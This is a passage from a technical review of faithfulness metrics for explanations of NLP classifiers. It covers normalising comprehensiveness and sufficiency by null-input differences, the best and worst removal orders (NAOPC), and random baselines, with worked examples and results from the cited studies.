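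FEVER is a better test because rationales are similarly long in both classes. The raw difference between the classes could arise because evidence that refutes a claim is more distinctive than evidence that supports it, or because the model predicts "supports" by default, so removing the evidence changes its output little. The difference disappeared after normalisation, which favours the second explanation.

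For Movie and MultiRC, Carton and colleagues conclude that the model's bias can't explain the difference, and suggest an interaction between the task and what the model learned. Their conclusion applies only to bias that appears on an empty input. Movie reviews average 774 words, and a classifier may default to one prediction for no text and another for a long review without a clear opinion.

Even a normalised score doesn't indicate whether a rationale is enough for a correct answer. Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it read only the human rationales. Accuracy fell significantly on e-SNLI, where raw reversed sufficiency was 0.77, and rose on MultiRC, where it was 0.85. SST's raw sufficiency was almost the same as MultiRC's, and its normalised sufficiency was higher, but its accuracy fell. Sufficiency measures whether the model keeps its prediction, including its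 mistakes, so a rationale that corrects a mistake lowers the score.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format, since the model was trained on full texts. When RoBERTa was trained on rationales alone, its accuracy on rationales improved in four of the six datasets, and in three of those it exceeded the accuracy of a model trained and tested on full texts. A low sufficiency score can therefore occur because the model wasn't trained on fragments, as well as because the rationale lacks information. The null difference has the same weakness, because an empty input is even less like the training texts.

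RoBERTa's accuracy was stable after one pass through the training data, but its normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating, and the highest scores didn't always coincide with the highest accuracy. Most of the changes were moderate, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could determine the result of a close comparison between models or explanation methods. Repeating such a comparison on several training runs is safer.

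Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, also studied human rationales, using BERT and three newer language models. They measured sufficiency as an unnormalised difference in the probability of the correct label. Dataset averages were mostly positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, so ModernBERT often gave the correct label a higher probability with the rationale alone than with the full text. On any single input, dividing by the null difference would change the size of the score but not its sign. The floor that Carton and colleagues use would hide much of this contrast between the models.

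Kamp and colleagues also found that inputs with the largest fall in probability tended to be ones the model classified correctly. They conclude that sufficiency captures the influence of the surrounding text more than the quality of the rationale. Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern. With two classes, a wrong prediction means the correct label's probability on the full text is below 0.50, so it must fall by less than 0.50, whereas after a correct prediction it can fall by up to 1. Comparing inputs with similar full-text probabilities would show how much of the pattern remains.

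### Why normalisation can reorder averages

Normalisation can't change which explanation method ranks higher on a single input. The methods are all tested on the same model and text, so they share the same null difference. Normalised comprehensiveness multiplies every raw score by the same positive number, and normalised sufficiency also shifts every score by the same amount. Shanklin and colleagues state the general rule that a positive rescaling and a shift preserve the ranking if they depend only on the model and the input. Clipping can create ties but can't reverse the order of two methods.

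Averages over several inputs are different. Suppose two methods explain the same model on two texts:

| | Null difference | Raw comprehensiveness, A | Raw comprehensiveness, B | Normalised, A | Normalised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Text 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

B leads on the raw means and A leads on the normalised means, although B leads on the first text and A on the second in both versions. Normalising turns a raw difference of 0.01 into 0.0125 on the first text and 0.10 on the second, which is eight times as much. Any raw lead for A above 0.0125 on the second text therefore outweighs B's raw lead of 0.10 on the first, and A's lead is 0.06.

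The normalised mean in the table is a mean of ratios. The evaluator could also calculate a ratio of means. If c is the raw comprehensiveness of each text, d is its null difference and n is the number of texts, the two averages are:

mean of ratios = (c₁/d₁ + … + cₙ/dₙ) / n

ratio of means = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / (d₁ + … + dₙ)

The ratio of means is 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.54 for A and 0.265 / 0.45 = 0.59 for B. This ratio always ranks methods in the same order as the raw means, because all methods share the same denominator. It is also the average of the per-text ratios, weighted by each text's null difference.

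The mean of ratios is a reasonable measure of the share of the model's shift from its default that a method accounts for on a typical text. But it gives raw differences the most weight where the null difference is smallest and measurement is least reliable. If each raw score has an error of about 0.02, the normalised error is 0.025 on the first text and 0.20 on the second. The ratio of means avoids this problem, but it gives almost no weight to texts for which the model predicts its default class.

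Ranking methods on one model and dataset doesn't require normalisation, so an evaluator can report raw means. For comparisons between models, classes or datasets, the ratio of means is safer if null differences vary widely. If the two kinds of average rank the methods differently, the cause is inputs with small null differences, which the evaluator should examine separately.

### What counts as empty

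An empty input can be a text with all its words deleted, a row of mask tokens or a row of zeros, and each can give a different null difference. Carton and colleagues delete the words but keep the special markers that the model expects at the start of a text and between its parts. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses a "zeroed out sequence". *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) masks all the text of a court case.

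Making the empty input by deleting every word removes the length of the text, while replacing the words with masks or zeros can preserve it. A model that has learned that long comments are rarely attacks can still use the length of a masked comment. "Zeroed out" can mean either replaced with vectors of zeros or replaced with token number 0, which stands for different things in different vocabularies.

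In tasks with a question and a document, the evaluator also has to decide whether the empty input keeps the question. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 on the full input, 0.60 with everything removed and 0.80 with only the question. The null difference is 0.35 if the question is removed and 0.15 if it stays. If removing a passage lowers the probability by 0.12, its normalised score is 0.34 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Keeping the question makes more sense if the explanation is meant to identify evidence in the document.

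Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking the words outside the rationale gave similar sufficiency scores. But their test always left the rationale in place, so it doesn't show that a model gives the same probability for a fully deleted text as for a fully masked one.

The evaluator should create the empty input with the same replacement rule as the other erasures. Suppose the full input gets 0.95, deleting everything gives 0.60 and zeroing everything gives 0.75. If the evaluator deletes rationales but uses the zeroed input as the reference, the null difference is 0.20, and deleting the whole text scores 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75 before clipping, whereas it would score 1 if the reference were also made by deletion.

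### Later use

Chrysostomou and Aletras used both normalised scores to test a method that chooses a rationale separately for each text. It tries several attribution methods, rationale lengths and rationale types, and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most. On each of four datasets, its rationales had significantly higher average normalised comprehensiveness than those of any single attribution method. This is to be expected, since the method selects for nearly the same thing that comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and the method did significantly better on it in 18 of 24 comparisons.

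Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, averaged the normalised scores over ERASER's five thresholds and used the same denominator for their soft-perturbation versions. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) averages over 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, then also divides by the score of a random baseline. Its final scores can therefore exceed 1 and don't mean the same thing as the other normalised scores.

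Printed formulas sometimes differ from the original. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) gives normalised sufficiency a denominator of 1 − S(r) instead of 1 − S(empty). In the first worked example, this would produce 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 instead of 0.86. The change is probably a misprint, because the paper also plots scores for 100% of the tokens, where S(r) is 1 and the printed formula would divide by zero. With the original formula, every attribution method scores 1 at that point, so scores there can't help to compare the methods.

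Researchers have also applied the null-input denominator to models that generate text, beginning with work such as *ReAGent* (2024). *Noiser* (2025) points out that generated text has no single predicted class whose probability the evaluator can follow. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) instead compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. They measure the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap, and divide the distance caused by an erasure by the distance caused by an all-zero input.

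The comprehensiveness version is not capped at 1, so it exceeds 1 when a partial erasure changes the output more than an empty input does. For the film-review classifier, the distance is 0.43 for erasing "superb" and 0.32 for the empty input, a ratio of 1.32. However, because a distance has no direction, an erasure that makes the model more confident in its original output also counts as an effect, whereas floored comprehensiveness would set it to zero.

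## Normalising against the best and worst removal orders

Dividing by the null difference corrects for what a model predicts without any text, but not for how the model combines the input words, which also limits the scores an explanation can reach. Edin and colleagues showed that each combination of model and input has its own lowest and highest possible AOPC. A score of 0.25 can therefore be close to the best possible for one model and poor for another.

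### Perfect attributions with different scores

Their simplest example uses two models that add up weighted features. Each model has four features, which are either on (1) or off (0):

model 1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

model 2 = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all the features are on. The weights are a perfect attribution, because switching off a feature always lowers the output by its weight. The table gives the averaged comprehensiveness (largest weights switched off first; higher is better) and sufficiency (smallest weights switched off first; lower is better).

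| Model | Order of erasure | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 erasures | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | largest first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | smallest first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | largest first | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | smallest first | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

Model 2 scores better on both metrics, although neither attribution contains any error. This is because 70% of its output comes from one feature, so the first erasure causes most of the drop in output. Dividing by the null difference wouldn't remove this advantage, since both models output 0 when every feature is off and the null difference is 1 for each.

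Relying on few features may be a good property in a model. Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately, using entropy, which increases as the weights are spread more evenly. Entropy is 1.85 bits for model 1 and 1.16 bits for model 2.

### Features that interact

The other two models in their example use logical conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

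OR model = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

These models have no separate weight for each feature, so Edin and colleagues tried all 24 orders of erasure and took the highest and lowest scores as the limits. The table gives one order that reaches each limit.

| Model | Order of erasure | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 erasures | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
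| OR | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.600 (highest) |
| OR | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 (lowest) |
| AND | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 (highest) |
| AND | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 (lowest) |

In the OR model the first erasure never has an effect, because the other feature in the pair is still there, whereas in the AND model every first erasure lowers the output. Even the worst possible ranking for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

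Large language models contain something similar to the OR model. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe how the attention mechanism can compensate for an erasure. In their example, two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight and value of 0. Removing the attention score of one of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Only removing both scores changes the output. They found this effect in all the inputs and language models they tested. Their experiments remove attention scores inside the network, not words from the input, so they don't show how much the effect changes the limits of AOPC.

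### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the range available for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The worst order for comprehensiveness then scores 0 and the best scores 1. Sufficiency uses the same two limits because it is the AOPC of the reversed ranking, but its best score is 0. The perfect attributions for the two linear models now both score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

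A raw comprehensiveness of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for model 1, 0.45 for model 2 and 1 for the OR model. The AND model can't produce a raw score as low as 0.60.

The formula above follows the paper's algorithm. The paper's equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead of the lower one, so its scores would run from −1 to 0. This looks like a misprint, but code written from the equation will produce the wrong scores.

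Very short texts need separate treatment. A one-token text can be erased in only one order, so the best and worst scores are equal and the formula divides by zero. A two-token text has two orders, so every explanation scores either 0 or 1 unless the two orders tie.

### Searching for the limits

The exact method scores every possible order. A text of N tokens has N! orders, and Edin and colleagues say the method needs N! forward passes, or runs of the model. But a program that stores each output needs far fewer, at most 2^N, because the output depends on which tokens are missing, not on their order of removal. The program can then work out the best order for each set of erased tokens from the best orders for sets with one token fewer.

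For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders. For the upper limit, it works like this:

1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order kept so far by every token it doesn't yet contain, and run the model on each result.
3. Add the new drop to the total for that order.
4. Keep the B orders with the highest totals, and repeat until they contain all the tokens.

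A second search keeps the lowest totals and finds the lower limit. Together the two searches cost about B × N² runs.

| Tokens | All orders (N!) | All sets of tokens (2^N) | Beam search with B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 32 | 125 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 4,096 | 720 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 50,000 |

Ordinary AOPC needs only N runs. Using BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, the search with a beam size of 5 took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. At that rate, a thousand texts of 512 tokens would take one A100 about a week. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so the evaluator computes them once and reuses them for every attribution method.

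A search with too small a beam can miss the best order. In the OR model, all four first erasures cause a drop of 0, so a search with B = 1 has to choose one arbitrarily. If it chooses x₃, the best next step is x₄, and the search ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The lower limit is still 0.325. A ranking that reaches the true maximum would then have an NAOPC of 0.275 / 0.075 = 3.67, when the highest possible value should be 1.

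Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the beam size until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. The second check matters because, in this example, an unlucky search with B = 2 could still return 0.40, while B = 4 always finds 0.60.

### What changed in real models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models on five datasets. They tested six sentiment classifiers on each of three sets of reviews labelled by sentiment: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2. They tested three other models on AG-News, which contains news texts, and the remaining three on SNLI, which contains sentence pairs for the same kind of task as XNLI.

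The eight attribution methods were attention weights, LIME, a Shapley method, three gradient methods, a method that erases a single token at a time, and DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers of the network. Edin and colleagues erased tokens by replacing them with a mask token, except in GPT-2, which has no mask token.

They first calculated exact limits for 339 Yelp reviews with at most 12 features. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. The limits also varied widely between inputs for the same model.

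On the longer texts, they compared rankings by raw AOPC with rankings by NAOPC. The table shows Kendall's tau between the two, calculated separately for rankings of models and of attribution methods.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
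| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation affected comprehensiveness for the sentiment models less than one might expect from the toy examples. Six models make 15 pairs, and a tau of 0.87 means that about one pair changed order. For sufficiency, between two and four pairs changed order.

The results for AG-News and SNLI are less certain because each has only three models, which gives three pairs to compare. The table also conflicts with the scores that Edin and colleagues plot for individual methods. According to the table, normalisation left the SNLI models in the same order on sufficiency. But in the plotted scores for attention weights, BERT goes from 0.13 to 0.40 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, goes from 0.32 to 0.36, so they change places. The order of the models barely changes in the plotted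 AG-News scores. The AG-News and SNLI rows of the table may be switched.

Whichever labels are correct, the plotted SNLI scores contain a complete reversal. These are the comprehensiveness scores for integrated gradients, a gradient method:

| Model | Raw AOPC | NAOPC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Normalisation mattered more for short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because models use only a few tokens of a long text. For example, if each of the linear models gets 96 extra features with a weight of 0, the range becomes 0.020 to 0.990 for model 1 and 0.014 to 0.996 for model 2. Both ranges are so close to 0 to 1 that rescaling changes little.

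A beam size of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News. On the short reviews, its normalised scores were within 0.04 of the exact ones. AG-News needed a beam size of 1,000, although its texts had a median of only 37 words. At that length, the search takes about 1.4 million runs per text, slightly more than a 512-token text needs with a beam size of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG-News models depend on combinations of words that the search has to remove together, as in the OR model, but they didn't test this.

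### Whether method rankings survive

Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation preserves the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Under the rescaling rule of Shanklin and colleagues, the ranking on a single input cannot change. The ranking of averages over many inputs still can, as with the null difference, but here the reason is that normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range between the best and worst scores.

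The correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 fit this. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.81 means that two or three pairs swapped order. For one of the AG-News models, LIME scores higher than attention weights on raw comprehensiveness (0.34 vs. 0.32) but lower on NAOPC (0.43 vs. 0.46).

An evaluator who wants to rank methods on one model can therefore use raw AOPC and skip the search for the best and worst removal orders. However, Edin and colleagues say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out that some of these comparisons need normalisation.

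### What a low normalised score means

An NAOPC of 0 corresponds to the worst possible removal order, which is usually much worse than chance. A random order averages 0.50 for both linear models. On comprehensiveness, it averages 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model, so a normalised score of 0.50 is better than chance for the OR model and worse than chance for the AND model.

The upper limit is the best score that any order can reach on one metric. It doesn't describe a perfect explanation either, because the order that reaches it may do badly on the other metric. In the OR model, the four rankings with the highest comprehensiveness put x₁ and x₂ at the top. Their sufficiency is 0.40, while the best possible is 0.325, so their normalised sufficiency is 0.27 instead of 0. The rankings with the best sufficiency have a normalised comprehensiveness of at most 0.36.

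Shapley values show what this means for a reasonable attribution. In both logical models, they divide the credit evenly within each pair, which gives x₁ and x₂ 0.35 each and x₃ and x₄ 0.15 each. With ties broken in numerical order, the scores are:

| Model | NAOPC, comprehensiveness (best is 1) | NAOPC, sufficiency (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| AND | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Both rows use the same attribution, which is fair to the features in both models. NAOPC corrects for the range of possible scores, but how a model combines its features still affects where an attribution falls within that range.

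This makes differences between real models hard to explain. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB, but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The raw scores were 0.63 and 0.29, so normalising narrowed the gap only from 0.34 to 0.31. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may process text in a way that violates the methods' assumptions, such as that features act independently. If so, the attributions are less faithful for RoBERTa. But its best removal order might also depend on interactions that no list of separate token scores can express. Comparing DecompX with a random order on each model would at least show whether it does much better than chance.

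The limits may also depend on unnatural inputs, because the search selects the masked texts with the most extreme outputs. An upper limit could therefore reflect an unusual output for one pattern of masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a condition for valid erasures that would rule out both the AOPC and its limits for a model that wasn't trained on masked text.

Results on GPT-2 give some evidence that this is a real problem. Edin and colleagues erased tokens in the model's input by replacing them with the end-of-text marker. On SNLI, the average drop was 0.56 whether they erased LIME's highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens first. They suspect that the markers changed the output. The normalised scores were 0.62 and 0.61, which look unremarkable on their own, so normalisation didn't reveal the fault. An evaluator can check for it by comparing the two directions of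 erasure, or by repeating the search with a different replacement rule.

Using a search to judge explanations is also circular, because the evaluator could present the removal order it finds as an explanation.

### Studies that compared raw scores

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compared raw AOPC across models. Five tested ways of training models to be more interpretable, for example by making them robust to small changes in the input. Three examined explanation methods in different settings, such as on unfamiliar data. Two studies trained models to produce explanations, and one proposed a self-explaining model.

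The training studies are especially vulnerable to this problem. If a new training method makes a model rely on fewer words, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both improve, as they do between linear models 1 and 2, even if the explanations were already perfect. Edin and colleagues didn't repeat the eleven studies with NAOPC, so their finding casts doubt on the studies' conclusions but doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

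*Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, from June 2026, still reports raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency and doesn't cite NAOPC, although two of its four authors also worked on NAOPC. It compares five large language models with versions that have had up to 16 attention layers removed. It concludes that removing layers often makes explanations less faithful, but acknowledges that the smaller models' lower confidence could explain part of the fall in both scores.

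Two of its results for LIME on BoolQ show why the limits matter:

| Model | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |

With 16 layers removed, Mistral answers yes/no questions at about chance accuracy, and its confidence hardly changes whether LIME's top tokens are removed or are the only ones kept. If the model barely responds to the text, no explanation could reach a high comprehensiveness, so we can learn little about LIME from its score of −0.003.

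Lower confidence alone can't explain the result for Llama-3, because it would reduce both scores, but sufficiency rose. LIME's explanations may have become less faithful. The same pattern would also appear if the model had begun to spread its reliance over more tokens, as in linear model 1, so the raw scores don't distinguish between the two possibilities.

Computing time is a serious obstacle to normalising such a study. It covers 200 texts from each of eight datasets and 17 versions of each of five models, which makes 136,000 combinations of text and model. At a minute each, the searches would take about 2,300 hours for a model the size of BERT. These models are roughly 60 times larger, and search time grows in proportion to model size, so the total would be well over 100,000 hours on a graphics processor. The whole study used only 6,000 or so. Normalising 50 texts for the original Llama-3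 and the version with one layer removed would need only 100 searches, or about 120 hours. That would be enough for a first check on the largest change in the table.

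## Comparing a score with random selections

A random baseline takes much less computation than finding the best and worst removal orders. It shows whether the score depends on which tokens the explanation chose. Erasing part of a text often lowers the model's confidence whichever part is erased, so a comprehensiveness of 0.40 is weak evidence that the explanation found important tokens if random tokens score 0.38.

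An explanation that does no better than random isn't always unfaithful. If a linear model gives each of four features a weight of 0.25, every removal order causes the same drops, and a perfect attribution gets exactly the random score. Zhao and Aletras describe a possible example, a news article whose tokens all got similar scores from integrated gradients. The attribution's normalised comprehensiveness was 0.186, compared with 0.194 for a random attribution. If the model relied on all the words equally, the attribution was correct, but comprehensiveness couldn't show that.

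### Running the comparison

For each text, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Note how many tokens the explanation selects, and whether they are single tokens, phrases or sentences.
2. Draw a random selection of the same size and kind, using only tokens that the explanation could also have selected.
3. Score it with the same replacement rule and the same formula.
4. Repeat this for M draws, and record the mean, the standard deviation and the number of draws that the explanation beats.

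For AOPC, each draw should be a random ranking of all the features, so that the larger selections contain the smaller ones, as they do in the explanation's ranking. Drawing a new set at each threshold gives the same mean but usually a smaller spread, which makes the explanation look more exceptional than it is.

### What a random baseline leaves in

The two linear models of Edin and colleagues show how much a random baseline corrects. Perfect attributions have a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other.

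In a random order, each feature is equally likely to be removed first, second, third or fourth, so it is missing for 4, 3, 2 or 1 of the four steps. The average is 2.5 steps out of 4, or 0.625, so each weight contributes 0.625 of its value to the expected AOPC. The weights add up to 1 in both models, so the expected random score is 0.625 for both. With N features, the expected random score is (N + 1) / (2N) times the total output.

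The table compares the perfect attributions with all 24 possible orders. The effect size is the difference from the random mean, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attribution | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Random mean | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Difference | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| Ratio | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Share of orders beaten | 96% | 96% |
| Effect size | 1.73 | 1.58 |
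| Chance-corrected score | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the random mean leaves the gap between the models at 0.15. The effect size even ranks model 1 higher, because model 2's random scores vary more, depending on when the feature with a weight of 0.7 is erased. A random baseline therefore doesn't make scores from different models comparable.

If features interact, the random mean does change with the model. It is 0.42 for the OR model from the previous section and 0.83 for the AND model. The AND model has the higher best score (0.925 against 0.60), but after subtracting the random mean, the OR model scores higher (0.18 against 0.09). Both models started from their best possible scores, so neither difference is evidence about faithfulness.

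Only the chance-corrected score gives the best order the same value in every model:

chance-corrected score = (score − random) / (best − random)

The chance-corrected score is 0 for an average random order and 1 for the best order. It can also show that a result with a high NAOPC is little better than chance. In the AND model, Shapley values have an NAOPC of 0.73, but a random order averages 0.67, so their chance-corrected score is only 0.18. The disadvantage is that the evaluator has to search for the best order.

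Each way of reporting the comparison hides something:

- The difference doesn't show how much better than random any explanation could be. A lead of 0.05 is excellent if the best possible lead is 0.06.
- The ratio doesn't show the size of the scores, since 0.80 against 0.37 and 0.080 against 0.037 both give 2.16. It also becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero. For sufficiency, it depends on the form of the metric. If the explanation scores 0.05 and random tokens 0.10 in difference form, the ratio is 0.50, or half the loss. In reversed form, the same results are 0.95 and 0.90, and the ratio is 1.06.
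- The percentile, or win rate, is the share of random draws that the explanation beats. A lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.30. An explanation that leads by 0.30 on one text and trails by 0.02 on two others has a positive average difference, but beats random on only a third of the texts.
- The effect size depends on how much the random scores vary, which is a property of the model and the text.
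- The chance-corrected score has no fixed minimum. The worst order scores −1 in both linear models, −0.5 in the OR model and −2 in the AND model. If the best order is barely better than random, small errors change the score a lot.

A report that gives the explanation's score, the random mean and the win rate lets readers work out most of the other forms.

### How many draws are enough

If the random scores have a standard deviation of s, the mean of M draws has a standard error of s / √M. The table uses s = 0.17, as in linear model 2. The last column gives the smallest p-value the test can produce, where p is (1 + the number of draws that score at least as well as the explanation) / (M + 1).

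| Draws | Standard error of the random mean | Standard error of a win rate near 50% | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 22 points | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 11 points | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 7 points | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 5 points | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.6 points | 0.001 |

These figures are for a single text. Averages over a dataset need fewer draws per text because the errors largely cancel. With 500 texts and one draw per text, the mean random score has a standard error of about 0.008. After that, most of the uncertainty comes from which texts are in the sample, and more draws don't reduce it.

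In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use 50 draws per text for large language models and 100 for smaller models such as BERT, usually with 500 texts per dataset. They estimate the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. Their score is the normalised sufficiency of the top 20% of tokens, without clipping.

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the test with the sentence "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78. The rationale "gorgeous, seductive" scores 0.72 alone and the empty input scores 0.50, so the normalised score is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The rationale scores better than 46 of 50 random selections. They call this strong faithfulness, but the p-value is 5 / 51 = 0.098, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

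A win rate of 92% is about as high as this example can reach, because the sentence has only five words. Five words form ten pairs, and one of them is the rationale itself, so about five of the 50 draws would tie with it, and ties don't count as wins. For texts this short, scoring every possible selection takes less computation and is more accurate. A 20-token text has 4,845 possible selections of four tokens, so the evaluator has to sample.

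### Matching the random selections to the explanation

For each text, the random selections should contain the same number of tokens as the explanation. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), the source of the earlier comparison of single tokens, token pairs and span pairs, instead matched the random baseline to the average number of tokens in an explanation over the dataset. Suppose that average is six, but the explanation of one 20-token text has two tokens. If one token in the text is decisive, a random selection of two tokens includes it 10% of the time, and a selection of six includes it 30% of the time.

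Explanations that consist of whole sentences need random sentences as rivals. Imagine a review with ten sentences of ten words each, where one sentence contains all the evidence and the model needs the entire sentence to use it. The table shows how often a random selection of ten words would succeed in each test:

| Random selection | Removes the evidence (comprehensiveness) | Preserves the evidence (sufficiency) |
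|---|---|---|
| One whole sentence | 10% | 10% |
| Ten scattered words | 67% | almost never |

Randomly scattered words are much too strong a baseline for a selected sentence on comprehensiveness, because damaging one word of the evidence is enough to change the prediction, but they are much too weak a baseline on sufficiency. A method that picked sentences at random would therefore seem worse than random on comprehensiveness and better than random on sufficiency.

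Sun and colleagues' results may include this effect. They attribute the good sufficiency of span pairs to the coherence of the remaining text, which their randomly selected tokens lack. Even so, span pairs and token pairs struggled to beat the random baseline on FEVER. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because FEVER's inputs are longer. Single tokens beat the baseline in every sufficiency and comprehensiveness test. In the comprehensiveness tests, span pairs also always beat it, but token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly fell below it.

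*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares the sentences selected by its proposed method with randomly selected ones, which are an appropriate baseline. The random sentences had negative scores on the paper's main faithfulness measure, while the method's selections had positive scores.

Random selections are harder to match for repetition. Zhao and Aletras examined a medical abstract using DeepLift, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. The top 20% of tokens according to DeepLift included several copies of "aliskiren" (a drug), "from" and "in". The random selection had fewer repeated words and higher normalised comprehensiveness (0.853 against 0.813). Zhao and Aletras suggest that random selections may sometimes be more informative because they are more varied.

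An evaluator can draw random selections with as many distinct words as the explanation, or erase every copy of each selected word for both the explanation and the random selections. But each additional property that the random selections must match changes what the test measures. If they must also contain as many adjectives as the explanation, then choosing adjectives over other words no longer improves the explanation's score relative to theirs, even if adjectives matter.

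### Random baselines on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) showed how misleading scores can be without a random baseline. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, they trained BERT on one of six review datasets and tested it on that dataset and two others. They compared five attribution methods with random scores, averaging normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness over 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

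They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar text, but the scores often rose. The table gives some results for the model trained on Yelp, and higher is better in every column. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Test texts | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
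| Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

From Yelp to SST, the sufficiency of scaled attention rises by 0.13, but its lead over random selections falls from 0.09 to 0.04. DeepLift's comprehensiveness also rises on the two unfamiliar datasets, SST and IMDB, while its lead over random stays at 0.04. Its ratio to random, however, falls from 1.33 on Yelp to 1.24 on SST and 1.21 on IMDB, so the conclusion depends on whether scores are compared by difference or by ratio.

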